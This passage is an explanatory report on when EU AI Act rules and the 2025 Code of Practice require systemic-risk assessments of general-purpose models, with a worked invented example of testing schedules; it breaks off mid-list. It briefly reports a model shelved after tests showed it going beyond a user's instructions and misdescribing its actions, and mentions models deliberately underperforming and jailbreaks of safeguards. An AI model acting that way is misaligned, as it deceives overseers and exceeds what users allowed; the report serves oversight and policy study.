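# When EU rules require systemic risk assessment of general-purpose AI models, and whether the timing catches capability jumps

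## Which models and companies do the EU rules cover, and what counts as an assessment?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool for sorting job applications. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Providers of the most advanced ones must also assess and mitigate "systemic risks" throughout a model's development and use.

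The Act does not specify exactly when providers must assess systemic risk. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) provides a timetable. Whether that timetable is good enough depends on how models change, because an assessment describes the model as it was when tested. After testing, a provider can keep training the model, connect it to new tools, or let it use more computing power on each answer, and any of these can make it more capable.

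### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

Under the Act, a systemic risk is one that comes specifically from "high-impact capabilities" and can significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because the model could do large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, expects this standard to change as models improve, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

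Article 51 of the Act adds a proxy that a company can check in advance. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The Commission's rough threshold for calling a model general-purpose is 10^23 FLOP, a hundred times lower. A model below 10^25 FLOP can still fall under the rules if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

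Providers must add up the computation used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating any non-public synthetic training data, including discarded samples. They may leave out evaluations and failed experiments. In distillation, where a "parent" model is used to train a smaller one, they may also leave out the computation that trained the parent. This last exclusion looks like a weakness, since a distilled model can inherit much of its parent's ability while its own count stays low. The capability test or designation would then have to bring the model under the systemic-risk rules.

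A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power well ahead, so the Commission's guidelines call for them to estimate it before the large pre-training run starts. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, should therefore usually hear of a model before the provider has trained it. The provider may argue against the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof, it cannot rely on planned safety measures, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

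The 10^25 threshold does not settle how many companies the rules cover. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In an accompanying statement, they warned that the threshold "may soon fail to capture only the most advanced models", citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They urged the Commission to use its powers to update the threshold. Parliament and the member states did not change it when they amended the Act in 2026.

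### Which companies count as providers

A provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This includes companies based outside the EU, which must appoint a representative inside it, and providers that give their models away. The Act relaxes some documentation duties for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk.

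A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. The indicative threshold in the European Commission's guidelines is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified one is too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties. The Commission thinks few modifications are currently that large. If a developer clearly and unequivocally excludes the EU market, a company that nevertheless builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the provider instead.

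### Article 55 and the Code

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, including by attacking their safeguards; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and keep the models and their physical infrastructure secure. It sets no date or interval for assessments. According to a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, providers should assess and mitigate these risks "continuously" throughout the model's lifecycle, which is demanding but hard to check.

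The Code specifies when this should happen. Independent experts wrote it with input from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the third is relevant here. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act.

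Although the Code has been judged "adequate", following it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following an official European standard would. The Code is meant to serve only until such standards exist. Signing has practical advantages because the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code and may count their adherence in their favour when setting fines. A provider that does not sign must show by other means how it complies. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a provider compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that it may face more requests for information and model access. The Code's deadlines therefore do not bind a company that has not signed, although they are the obvious benchmark for judging it.

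Most leading Western developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Cohere. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list. Article 55 still applies to any of these four companies that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, but they have not publicly committed to the Code's timetable. A company can also sign without having a model with systemic risk, so fewer providers run these assessments than have signed the Code.

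### One model, many versions

Under the European Commission's guidelines, duties that apply throughout a model's lifecycle begin at the start of the large pre-training run, the main run on a vast amount of data that builds the model's general abilities. Smaller experimental runs beforehand do not count. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether before or after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers constantly refine, compress and merge their models, so a narrower boundary would be hard to draw.

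The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so providers have to work with this definition for now.

Under the European Commission's text of the Code, one model can have many versions, for example with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. When signatories assess "the model", they must consider all the versions that together make up its systemic risk: the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A provider therefore cannot assess only the safeguarded version that the public sees.

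Placing on the market means the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, paid or free. The Commission's examples include access through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website and a phone app. The Commission also counts internal use if the work is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model is placed on the market only once, because the definition covers only the first supply and later versions count as the same model. The Code's rules for changes and updates apply to those versions instead.

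### Two levels of scrutiny

Signatories work with two kinds of check, and much depends on the difference between them.

The smaller assessment is the lighter-touch evaluation, a quick test that a provider can often automate. Signatories run these tests at trigger points throughout the model's lifecycle, such as a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development or a new group of users. They choose the trigger points and must justify their choice. If a result is worrying, the signatory must investigate more broadly or more deeply, up to and including a full assessment.

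A full assessment, which the Code calls a "full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process", has four steps. First, the signatory identifies the risks and writes scenarios of how each might come about. Second, it analyses each risk, combining tests of the model with outside information, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Third, it decides whether the risks are acceptable, using risk tiers, which are measurable levels defined mainly by capability. These must include at least one tier the model has not yet reached, and the signatory must leave a safety margin, partly to allow for capability gains after the assessment. Fourth, if the risks are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the process, and it may not proceed until the risks are acceptable.

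Tests in a full assessment must meet standards that do not apply to lighter-touch evaluations. The European Commission's Code calls for results that other researchers could reproduce and that are informative about behaviour outside the laboratory. Testers must try to bring out the model's full capabilities, a process known as elicitation, with at least the skill of the people likely to misuse it. They must also guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. A clean result from a lighter-touch evaluation is therefore much weaker evidence than one from a full assessment, because it may only show that the testers did not try very hard to bring out what the model can do.

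Even in a full assessment, signatories may reuse any part of an earlier one that is still appropriate. That is sensible for a small update, but it means an outsider cannot infer from the word "full" how much new testing took place.

Every signatory must assess four risks in each full assessment:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier to bring about, or worse in their effects.
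- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyber-attacks on a large scale, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must use risk tiers for these four systemic risks. They must also search for others, such as risks to critical infrastructure or democratic processes, and may use different criteria for those if tiers are unsuitable.

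### The Framework and the Model Report

Signatories record this work in two documents. One of them, the Framework, describes how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk across all its models, including the trigger points, the risk tiers, and the safeguards each tier would require. In it, the signatory must also forecast its own capability jumps by estimating when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far.

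The signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report, which usually covers a single model. The signatory must explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, give the test results, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions comes about, the signatory has to reconsider whether the risks are acceptable. The report also outlines how the signatory intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions and more advanced models may differ from the current ones in what they can do and how they tend to behave.

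### Dates, and what the 2026 amendments changed

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* for the technology site The Next Web. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, request safeguards or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

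Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's guidelines extend this grace period to such a model's entire lifecycle. Because the definition of a model is broad, a version released in late 2026 could still have the longer deadline if it comes from a pre-training run whose first product reached the EU in, say, June 2025. Providers seldom disclose which run a release comes from, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens.

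The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), less than a week before the enforcement powers began. It did not change Articles 51 and 55, so providers' duties on systemic risk remain the same. The recitals that explain the postponed dates concern high-risk AI systems and the marking of AI-generated content.

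The amendment rewrites one paragraph of the chapter on general-purpose models, Article 56(6), which covers codes of practice. It takes away the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal act and so give it general validity across the EU, on the ground that codes "have limited legal effect" and do not need such approval. This removes one way the Code's timetable might have come to apply to Meta and other non-signatories.

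For signatories, the timetable comes down to these moments:

| When | What the signatory must do |
|---|---|
| At trigger points of its own choosing, throughout the lifecycle | Lighter-touch evaluation |
| Before placing the model on the market | Full assessment and Model Report |
| When it has reason to think that the case for the model's safety no longer holds | Full assessment and updated Model Report |
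| At least every six months, for its most capable models on the market | Full assessment and updated Model Report, with some exceptions |
| From release until withdrawal | Post-market monitoring of the model's capabilities, behaviour and effects |
| At least every 12 months after placing a model on the market | Review of the Framework |

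## What checks are required while a model is being developed?

Before training starts, a provider must estimate how much computation the model will take. It must notify the European Commission if the total will exceed 10^25 FLOP. If it has signed the Code, it must also confirm its Framework within a few weeks and test the model at points it chooses, from the start of pre-training onwards.

An invented example, Model M, shows how the dates fit together:

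| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The provider completes its compute estimate, which is above the threshold |
| 25 January | It notifies the Commission, on the last day allowed |
| 1 February | Pre-training starts, and with it the duty to assess the model continuously |
| 22 February | Last day to confirm the Framework |
| 1 March | Last day to give the AI Office the Framework, if the provider confirmed it on 22 February |

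### The compute estimate and the notification

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider can estimate training compute either from the hardware (how many chips will run and for how long) or from the model's architecture and the amount of training data. For language models, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, then by six.

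Suppose a provider plans to train Model M, which will have 300 billion parameters, on 40 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider plans to use another 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The total is 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times the threshold.

The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it, including any approximations. Under the guidelines, it does not need to include test results or describe safeguards at this stage. But a provider that wants to argue that its model is not among the most advanced should add actual or forecast benchmark scores, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's design, training data and expected use of tools. If the Commission accepts the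 argument, the systemic-risk duties end when the provider hears of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

A provider has at most two weeks to notify, and the European Commission's *Article 52*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires notification "without delay" once the provider knows that the model will meet the threshold. The guidelines count the two weeks from the compute estimate, so a provider could gain time by estimating late. If M's provider had finished its estimate on 31 January, the day before the run, it could have argued that it had until 14 February to notify. But a company that had reserved enough chips for eight times the threshold would struggle to claim that it did not know the model would meet it.

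Article 52 does not require the provider to wait for the Commission's reply before it starts training. M's provider starts pre-training a week after notifying the Commission, which is not required to have read the notification by then.

A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must still track its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's lifecycle. Suppose a company plans a model at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, then decides to add reinforcement learning that will bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the total will pass the threshold, even if the model is already on sale. If it fails to do so, the Commission can designate the model and fine the company. The systemic-risk duties then apply from when the model met the legal condition, even if this was discovered later.

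### Confirming the Framework

Under the European Commission's Code, a signatory must confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market. The earlier date applies. For Model M, that is 22 February, since release is still some way off. The release date can determine the deadline when a company crosses the threshold late in development. For example, a signatory that notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to release on 22 March has until 8 March.

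The signatory must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy of the Framework within five business days of confirming it. The same deadline applies to every update.

A company that already sells a model with systemic risk should have a Framework in place when it starts developing the next one, but it may still have to revise that Framework. Signatories must reassess the Framework if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is no longer adequate. One of the Code's examples is a material change in how they develop models that could make the risks of at least one model unacceptable. A new training method that makes capabilities improve much faster might qualify.

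If M's provider is preparing its first Framework, it must assess the model continuously from 1 February, but the Framework, which sets out its trigger points, is not due until three weeks later. At a steady pace, three weeks of a twelve-week run would use a quarter of M's pre-training compute, or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is already above the Act's threshold. The provider must still test the model at appropriate points during those weeks, but it may not yet have written down what those points are.

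### What continuous assessment involves

The main duty during development is in the second paragraph of the Code's Measure 1.2. Throughout the model's lifecycle, signatories must do the following:

1. Run lighter-touch evaluations at appropriate trigger points.
2. Monitor the model after placing it on the market.
3. Take account of relevant information about serious incidents.
4. Assess the model more broadly or more deeply, or carry out a full assessment, depending on what the first three steps turn up.
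5. Put safeguards in place in light of the results, and deal with any serious incidents.

Providers can assess risk "continuously" without testing all the time. In its guidelines, the European Commission says that they may combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. The effort should be proportionate to the risk, so a provider can reasonably do less to assess a half-trained model that performs worse than its previous model.

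Before release there is no market to monitor and serious incidents should be rare, so checks during development depend mostly on the trigger points. The Code sets no date for a full assessment before the one required ahead of release. If the results of the lighter-touch evaluations never cause concern, a provider can finish pre-training and fine-tuning without fully assessing the model.

The results also affect how well the provider has to protect the model. The Code lets signatories strengthen their security in stages as a model becomes more capable, and it exempts a model from the security commitment while it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Model M would probably be exempt early in pre-training. At some point it would overtake the best downloadable model, and its provider would then need adequate protection against theft. Without tests during training,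 the provider would have to guess when that happened.

Other safeguards can begin before release. The Code's examples include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and restricting who can use it. Filtering is much easier before the model has learned from the data, which is a reason to test smaller or earlier versions for dangerous knowledge.

### Six kinds of trigger point

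The European Commission's Code gives six examples of what a trigger point can be based on: time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute and affordances.

The simplest trigger is based on **time**. M's provider could test the model on the first Monday of each month, whatever stage the work has reached. This helps with gradual change, such as a series of small fine-tuning updates, none of which seems important enough to test on its own. But the model would be tested no more often during rapid training than during bug fixing.

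**Training compute** ties testing to the amount of work done. A provider would normally space these tests by multiples, such as every doubling, because a fixed amount of extra training matters less as the total grows. If M's provider starts at 1 × 10^25 FLOP and tests at each doubling, the next tests come at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25:

| Total training compute | Where Model M is in its training |
|---|---|
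| 1 × 10^25 FLOP | 14% of the way through pre-training |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 28% of the way through pre-training |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 56% of the way through pre-training |
| 8 × 10^25 FLOP | End of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |

The provider does not test M during the last 44% of pre-training, or between pre-training and fine-tuning. If it tested at every fourfold increase instead, it would test M at 1 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 and not again during the planned training. Whether these intervals are short enough depends on how suddenly dangerous capabilities appear.

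Some developers measure effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms. If a new training method gets the same performance from half the computation, each FLOP counts twice as much. Effective compute tracks capability more closely than a raw FLOP count, but developers have to estimate the adjustment, and two of them could reasonably arrive at different figures for the same run.

Triggers based on **development stage** can fill the gap that the doublings leave. M's provider could test the model when pre-training ends and again after each round of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Those later rounds account for only a tenth of M's planned compute, but a round consisting largely of programming tasks could add more to the model's hacking ability than a tenth of pre-training would.

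The **user access** trigger is a change in who can use the model. Suppose 30 researchers have been working with M and the provider wants to open it to 2,000 employees or to a group of outside testers. The model is the same, but more people could misuse it or discover capabilities the researchers missed.

**Inference compute** is the computing power a model uses when it answers, rather than during training. M's provider might let the model work on a problem for an hour instead of a minute. The model could then solve problems it couldn't solve before, even though its parameters have not changed.

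**Affordances** are what the model's setting lets it do. M can describe a cyber-attack if it can only produce text, and it can attempt one once it has internet access and can run its own programs. M's provider could therefore test the model before giving it either affordance.

Wider access, longer answers and new tools have a practical advantage as triggers for a check, because the provider decides on these changes in advance and can test the model before they take effect. But a test at the end of a training phase comes after the model has gained any new capabilities during that phase.

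### How much freedom the provider has

The Code's six kinds of points are only examples, so a signatory may use some of them, all of them or others. But the points must be "appropriate", and the signatory must justify in its Framework both the points and how it uses them.

Two other parts of the Code limit this freedom. Signatories must read all its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A schedule that met the wording but would predictably miss large changes should therefore not count as compliant. The Framework as a whole must also be state of the art, a standard that the Code sets above ordinary best practice. If other leading developers tested at every doubling, a signatory that tested at every tenfold increase would need to justify the longer interval.

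A convincing justification would probably rely on the provider's own records. M's provider could show how much its earlier models improved with each doubling of compute, and argue that one more doubling is very unlikely to take M from well below a risk tier to above it. To test less often later, the provider would have to update the Framework, explain in a changelog how and why it changed, and give the AI Office the new version.

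An earlier version of the Code, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), was more specific about trigger points, which it called "milestones". It came out in March 2025, four months before the final text. According to the wording quoted in Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”*, a critical essay published the following week, providers would have had to define and document milestones before training started. For Model M, that means by 1 February, so the three-week gap would not have existed. For training compute, the draft suggested a milestone at every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute.

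METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has written a sample Framework based on the final Code. Its choices show how a developer might fill in what the Code leaves open:

| Basis for the trigger | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 | METR's example, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Not among the examples | Named | Not listed |
| Training compute | Every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute | Named, without a figure | Every doubling of effective compute |
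| Development stage | During or after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Named | After each post-training phase |
| User access | Before more people get access | Named | Before new teams get access |
| Inference compute | Not among the examples | Named | Not listed separately |
| Affordances | Before the model gets network, internet or hardware access | Named | Before the model gets new tools or other abilities |
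| Test results | At set levels of training loss or test performance | Not named | When the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks |
| Internal use | Not among the examples | Not named | Before the model runs significant internal operations |

(Training loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts its training data, and it falls as the model learns.)

The final Code lists more kinds of trigger than the draft but gives no numbers. It adds time and inference compute, and leaves out test results. Leaving out test results matters less because the provider must consider a closer look after a worrying result anyway.

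The Code also became less strict about the tests. In the European Commission's third draft, a provider could use a simple test instead of a more elaborate one if the simple test was rigorous and conclusively ruled out a given level of risk. The final text sets no such condition for lighter-touch evaluations.

The drafters gave providers flexibility for practical reasons. They wrote in the third draft that they had added new ways to define milestones to allow for technical change. They had also dropped the second draft's fixed six-monthly re-evaluation to avoid unnecessary work. The final Code restored a six-monthly duty, but only for a signatory's most capable models on the market. It sets no minimum frequency for models in development.

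### What developers have chosen

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written as if by an imaginary developer, and any company may copy it. In the version of 18 November 2025, the developer starts assessing systemic risks when pre-training begins and runs lighter-touch evaluations at the trigger points in the table. At each trigger point, it determines which risk tiers the model has reached and applies the matching safeguards.

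Under METR's list, the provider would test Model M at each doubling, after pre-training if benchmarks show new capabilities, and after every later training phase. It would test again before giving M to another team, connecting it to new tools or relying on it for important work inside the company. These tests cover the long stretch without a compute trigger fairly well, if the provider runs benchmarks often enough to notice new capabilities. The list has no calendar trigger, so a model that the provider neither trains further nor gives new abilities could go untested for a long time before release.

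The example is limited evidence of good practice. METR does not consider it state of the art, and does not claim that it would reduce risks to an acceptable level or that it reflects what METR would recommend without regulation. It also omits the hardest part, the justification for the trigger points, and has only a placeholder for the developer to fill in.

An earlier version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based on the third draft of the Code, was less demanding. In it, METR listed several milestones and told developers to pick one or two. METR recommended testing at every doubling of effective compute and before using the model to run significant internal operations. By November, METR had combined most of the milestones into a single list for the developer to follow.

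The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy that took effect in September 2023, set fixed intervals for testing. It called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. For Model M, the fourfold rule alone would leave the second half of training untested, but the three-month rule would limit how long the model could go without a test.

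Under its first policy, Anthropic needed these tests to know how close a model was to the next capability level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic had defined capability levels and the protections each would require. It had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. GovAI describes the policy's 24 February 2026 version as a substantial update.

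The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has applied since 8 July 2026. It is organised around a safety roadmap and a series of Risk Reports, with a section on the reports' scope and timing, and it has rules for outside review. However, a risk report is different from a test during training. For the EU, the trigger points that count are those in the Framework that a signatory gives to the AI Office, whatever its voluntary policy contains.

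### When a result calls for a closer look

The Code lets the signatory decide which results should lead to a full assessment. In METR's November example, the developer carries out a full assessment whenever the model's capabilities have changed materially or will do so, and a lighter-touch test may reveal such a change. This rule is clearer than the Code's, although the developer still has to decide which changes are material.

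The Code is firmer about how signatories must respond when risks are too high. A signatory must act before going further if the risks are unacceptable or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon will be. A provider that sees a model approaching a risk tier therefore cannot wait for the next trigger point.

In the August 2025 version of METR's example, a model reaches one possible risk tier if, with good elicitation, it can solve hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, succeeding half the time. Suppose Model M manages one-hour challenges at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and three-hour challenges at 4 × 10^25. If its ability triples again with the next doubling of compute, it will manage nine-hour challenges at 8 × 10^25 and reach the tier before training ends.

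In METR's example, the developer must have security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing a model that reaches this tier before it develops such a model. M's provider would therefore have to prepare while M was still at three hours. The provider should also treat the three-hour result with caution, because it comes from a quick test and M could be closer to the tier than it appears.

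METR's earlier edition contains a useful routine for this situation. At each milestone, the developer asks whether the model could foreseeably reach a higher tier before the next assessment. If so, it prepares the safeguards first and pauses development for more tests if necessary. It also records the results and its reasons. If a large gain might take the model into a new tier, senior managers review these records before work continues. The Code does not prescribe these steps, but a signatory could write them into its Framework.

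All of this assumes that quick tests measure something that matters. Inference Magazine doubted it, citing a student who built a nuclear fusor, a small fusion device, in his kitchen in 36 hours with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A multiple-choice test might show that a model knows a lot about fusors, but few developers would stop training because of a high score. To find out how much the model helps a beginner, they would have to watch beginners try to build one, and repeating that at every milestone would be slow and expensive. More realistic automated tests are also hard to interpret. If 100 copies of a model try to plan the device and order the parts, it is unclear whether the developer should pause when six succeed or only when 60 do.

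The magazine worried mainly that the AI Office would use vague words such as "appropriate", which the magazine counted 107 times in the draft's safety and security section, to demand long and frequent pauses in training. The final Code makes such demands less likely because it allows quick tests during development and lets the provider choose the trigger points. Test results are still hard to interpret, and the freedom to choose trigger points now makes it easier for the provider to decide that a result does not matter.

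A provider can reduce this problem by deciding before training how it will respond to particular results. For example, M's provider could commit to a full assessment as soon as the model solves half of the two-hour hacking challenges, well short of the eight-hour tier. The Framework is the natural place for this commitment, since signatories must describe both when their trigger points occur and how they use them.

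## What must be finished before a model is placed on the market?

Before a signatory to the European Commission's Code places a model on the EU market, it must complete a full assessment and find the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must also give the AI Office a Model Report by the time of release. In some cases it can submit the report up to 15 business days late, but it must still finish the assessment before release.

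Suppose the provider of Model M plans to release it on Wednesday 1 September 2027. Leaving public holidays aside, these are the latest possible dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 July 2027 | Open a public call for outside evaluators, if the provider needs one and keeps it open for 20 business days |
| 4 August | Start a 20-business-day round of tests |
| 31 August | Finish the tests and decide whether the risks are acceptable |
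| 1 September | Release the model and deliver the Model Report, or an interim report |
| 22 September | Deliver the full Model Report, if the provider may delay it |

This schedule leaves almost no time to discuss the results and none to fix a problem, so a careful provider would start several weeks earlier.

### The four steps of a full assessment

M's provider begins by listing the risks, including the four that every signatory must assess, and writing scenarios for each. One scenario might describe a criminal group that uses M to find flaws in hospital software and then locks patient records in several countries.

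The second step is analysis, in which the provider estimates the risk in each scenario, using model tests and information such as records of past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts. For the hospital scenario, it would have to consider how many criminal groups might try this, how much M would help them, and how quickly hospitals could repair the flaws. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate" or a range of probabilities and costs.

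Before the Code, companies typically compared test results with capability thresholds and did not estimate the risk itself, according to *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary published two days after the Code.

In the third step, the provider decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, allowing for a safety margin. The provider sets the limits itself, whereas in US aviation the regulator sets the limit, which AI Frontiers gives as less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers must at least define their limits in advance, which stops them from adjusting the limits to suit a release. But a provider can still change a limit shortly before a release by updating its Framework, as long as it tells the AI Office.

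If a risk is not acceptable, the provider's fourth step is to add safeguards and start again from the first step. It has to reconsider the whole list of risks because a safeguard can create a new one. For example, training a model on examples of bad behaviour to reduce one risk can make later bad behaviour harder to spot, which might make loss of control more likely.

### What makes the tests stricter

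Appendix 3 of the Code sets the standards for the tests in a full assessment.

The results must be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside the laboratory, and reproducible. To make them accurate, testers can use large samples, check that the model did not see the test questions in training, repeat the tests under different conditions, and read the model's attempts instead of just counting the successes. They must also do some open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody predicted.

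Testers must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and give the model the kind of tools it will have in real products. These requirements can change whether a model reaches a risk tier. Suppose a quick test at the end of training shows that M can solve hacking challenges that take an expert six hours, below its provider's eight-hour risk tier. With better tools and more computing time, M solves nine-hour challenges half the time and reaches the tier.

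Whether M's cyber risk is acceptable depends on its safeguards, so the provider must test those too. Testers try to get past them with jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions) and by fine-tuning the model to stop refusing. The more the provider relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test it. The provider must also consider how likely the safeguard is to become less effective later.

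The provider normally needs independent outside evaluators too. It may go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. It may also go without them if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, a model that already counts as a safe reference.

The AI Office is still working out who qualifies as an independent external evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop at which the AI Office presented a draft system for scoring evaluators on their expertise and their independence from providers. Experts from 19 organisations attended, and some suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office published its views in October and said they might change.

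Finally, the testers need enough time. The Code gives the example of at least 20 business days, which covers designing or adapting the tests, fixing errors in them, running them and analysing the results. This is an example and not a minimum, so a provider could justify a shorter period. A team with a well-established test could prepare before it receives the model and need less time with it, while a new kind of test could take longer. The same standard applies to outside evaluators.

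### Reusing earlier results

A provider can reuse an earlier result if it is still appropriate, which depends on what has changed since the test. Suppose M's provider tests a version of the model thoroughly in June and then spends July adjusting M's tone. It could reasonably reuse the June results on virology. If it instead spent July training M on programming tasks, it would need new results on hacking.

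The Code sets no maximum age for test results and does not expressly require tests on the exact version that the provider releases. But the assessment must cover the most advanced versions of the model, so results from an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) count only if they still hold. A worrying result usually holds for longer than a reassuring one. For example, if the June version of a model could help someone build a weapon, the September version probably can too, but if the June version lacked that ability, further training might have added it.

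Lighter-touch evaluations are useful for checking whether an earlier full result is out of date, though they cannot simply replace the stricter tests. For example, M's provider could run the same short set of tests on the June and September versions and investigate any area where the scores differ.

### Deciding whether to release

Measure 4.2 of the Code applies to developing and using a model as well as to releasing it. If the signatory does not find the risks acceptable, it must hold the model back or restrict access as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

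Suppose M's first round ends on 31 August. Testers have got past its cyber safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts, and the provider's Framework allows no more than two. The provider cannot release M the next day. If it spends three weeks improving the safeguards, until 21 September, the new date depends on how much it has to test again:

- **Safeguard tests only:** if the model's abilities have not changed and five business days are enough, testing ends on 28 September and M can come out on 29 September, four weeks late.
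- **All the tests:** another 20 business days take the provider to 19 October, and M can come out on 20 October, seven weeks late.

The provider would have to start testing by 16 June to leave time for a complete second round before a 1 September release. It could save time by asking testers for early findings, so that it can begin fixing a problem before the first round ends.

OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the release was planned for October, so the company acted at most about a month before the planned launch.

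Tests had shown that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to describe its actions accurately, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). These are propensities, and a provider that defined its risk tiers only by capability could have missed them. The Code allows but does not require tiers to account for propensities.

The provider makes the decision itself and does not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. In the Model Report, it must explain how it decided and whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt a rollout but argued that such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process alone (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

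Barez also warned that a model can improve on the tests that revealed a problem while the problem remains. M's provider should not rely on the same 100 jailbreak attempts in the second round. New attempts by different testers would show whether the safeguards had really improved.

### What may arrive late

Measure 7.7 allows a signatory to delay the Model Report by up to 15 business days if the signatory sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. For M, the interim report would be due on or very soon after 1 September and the full report by 22 September.

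The interim report must contain:

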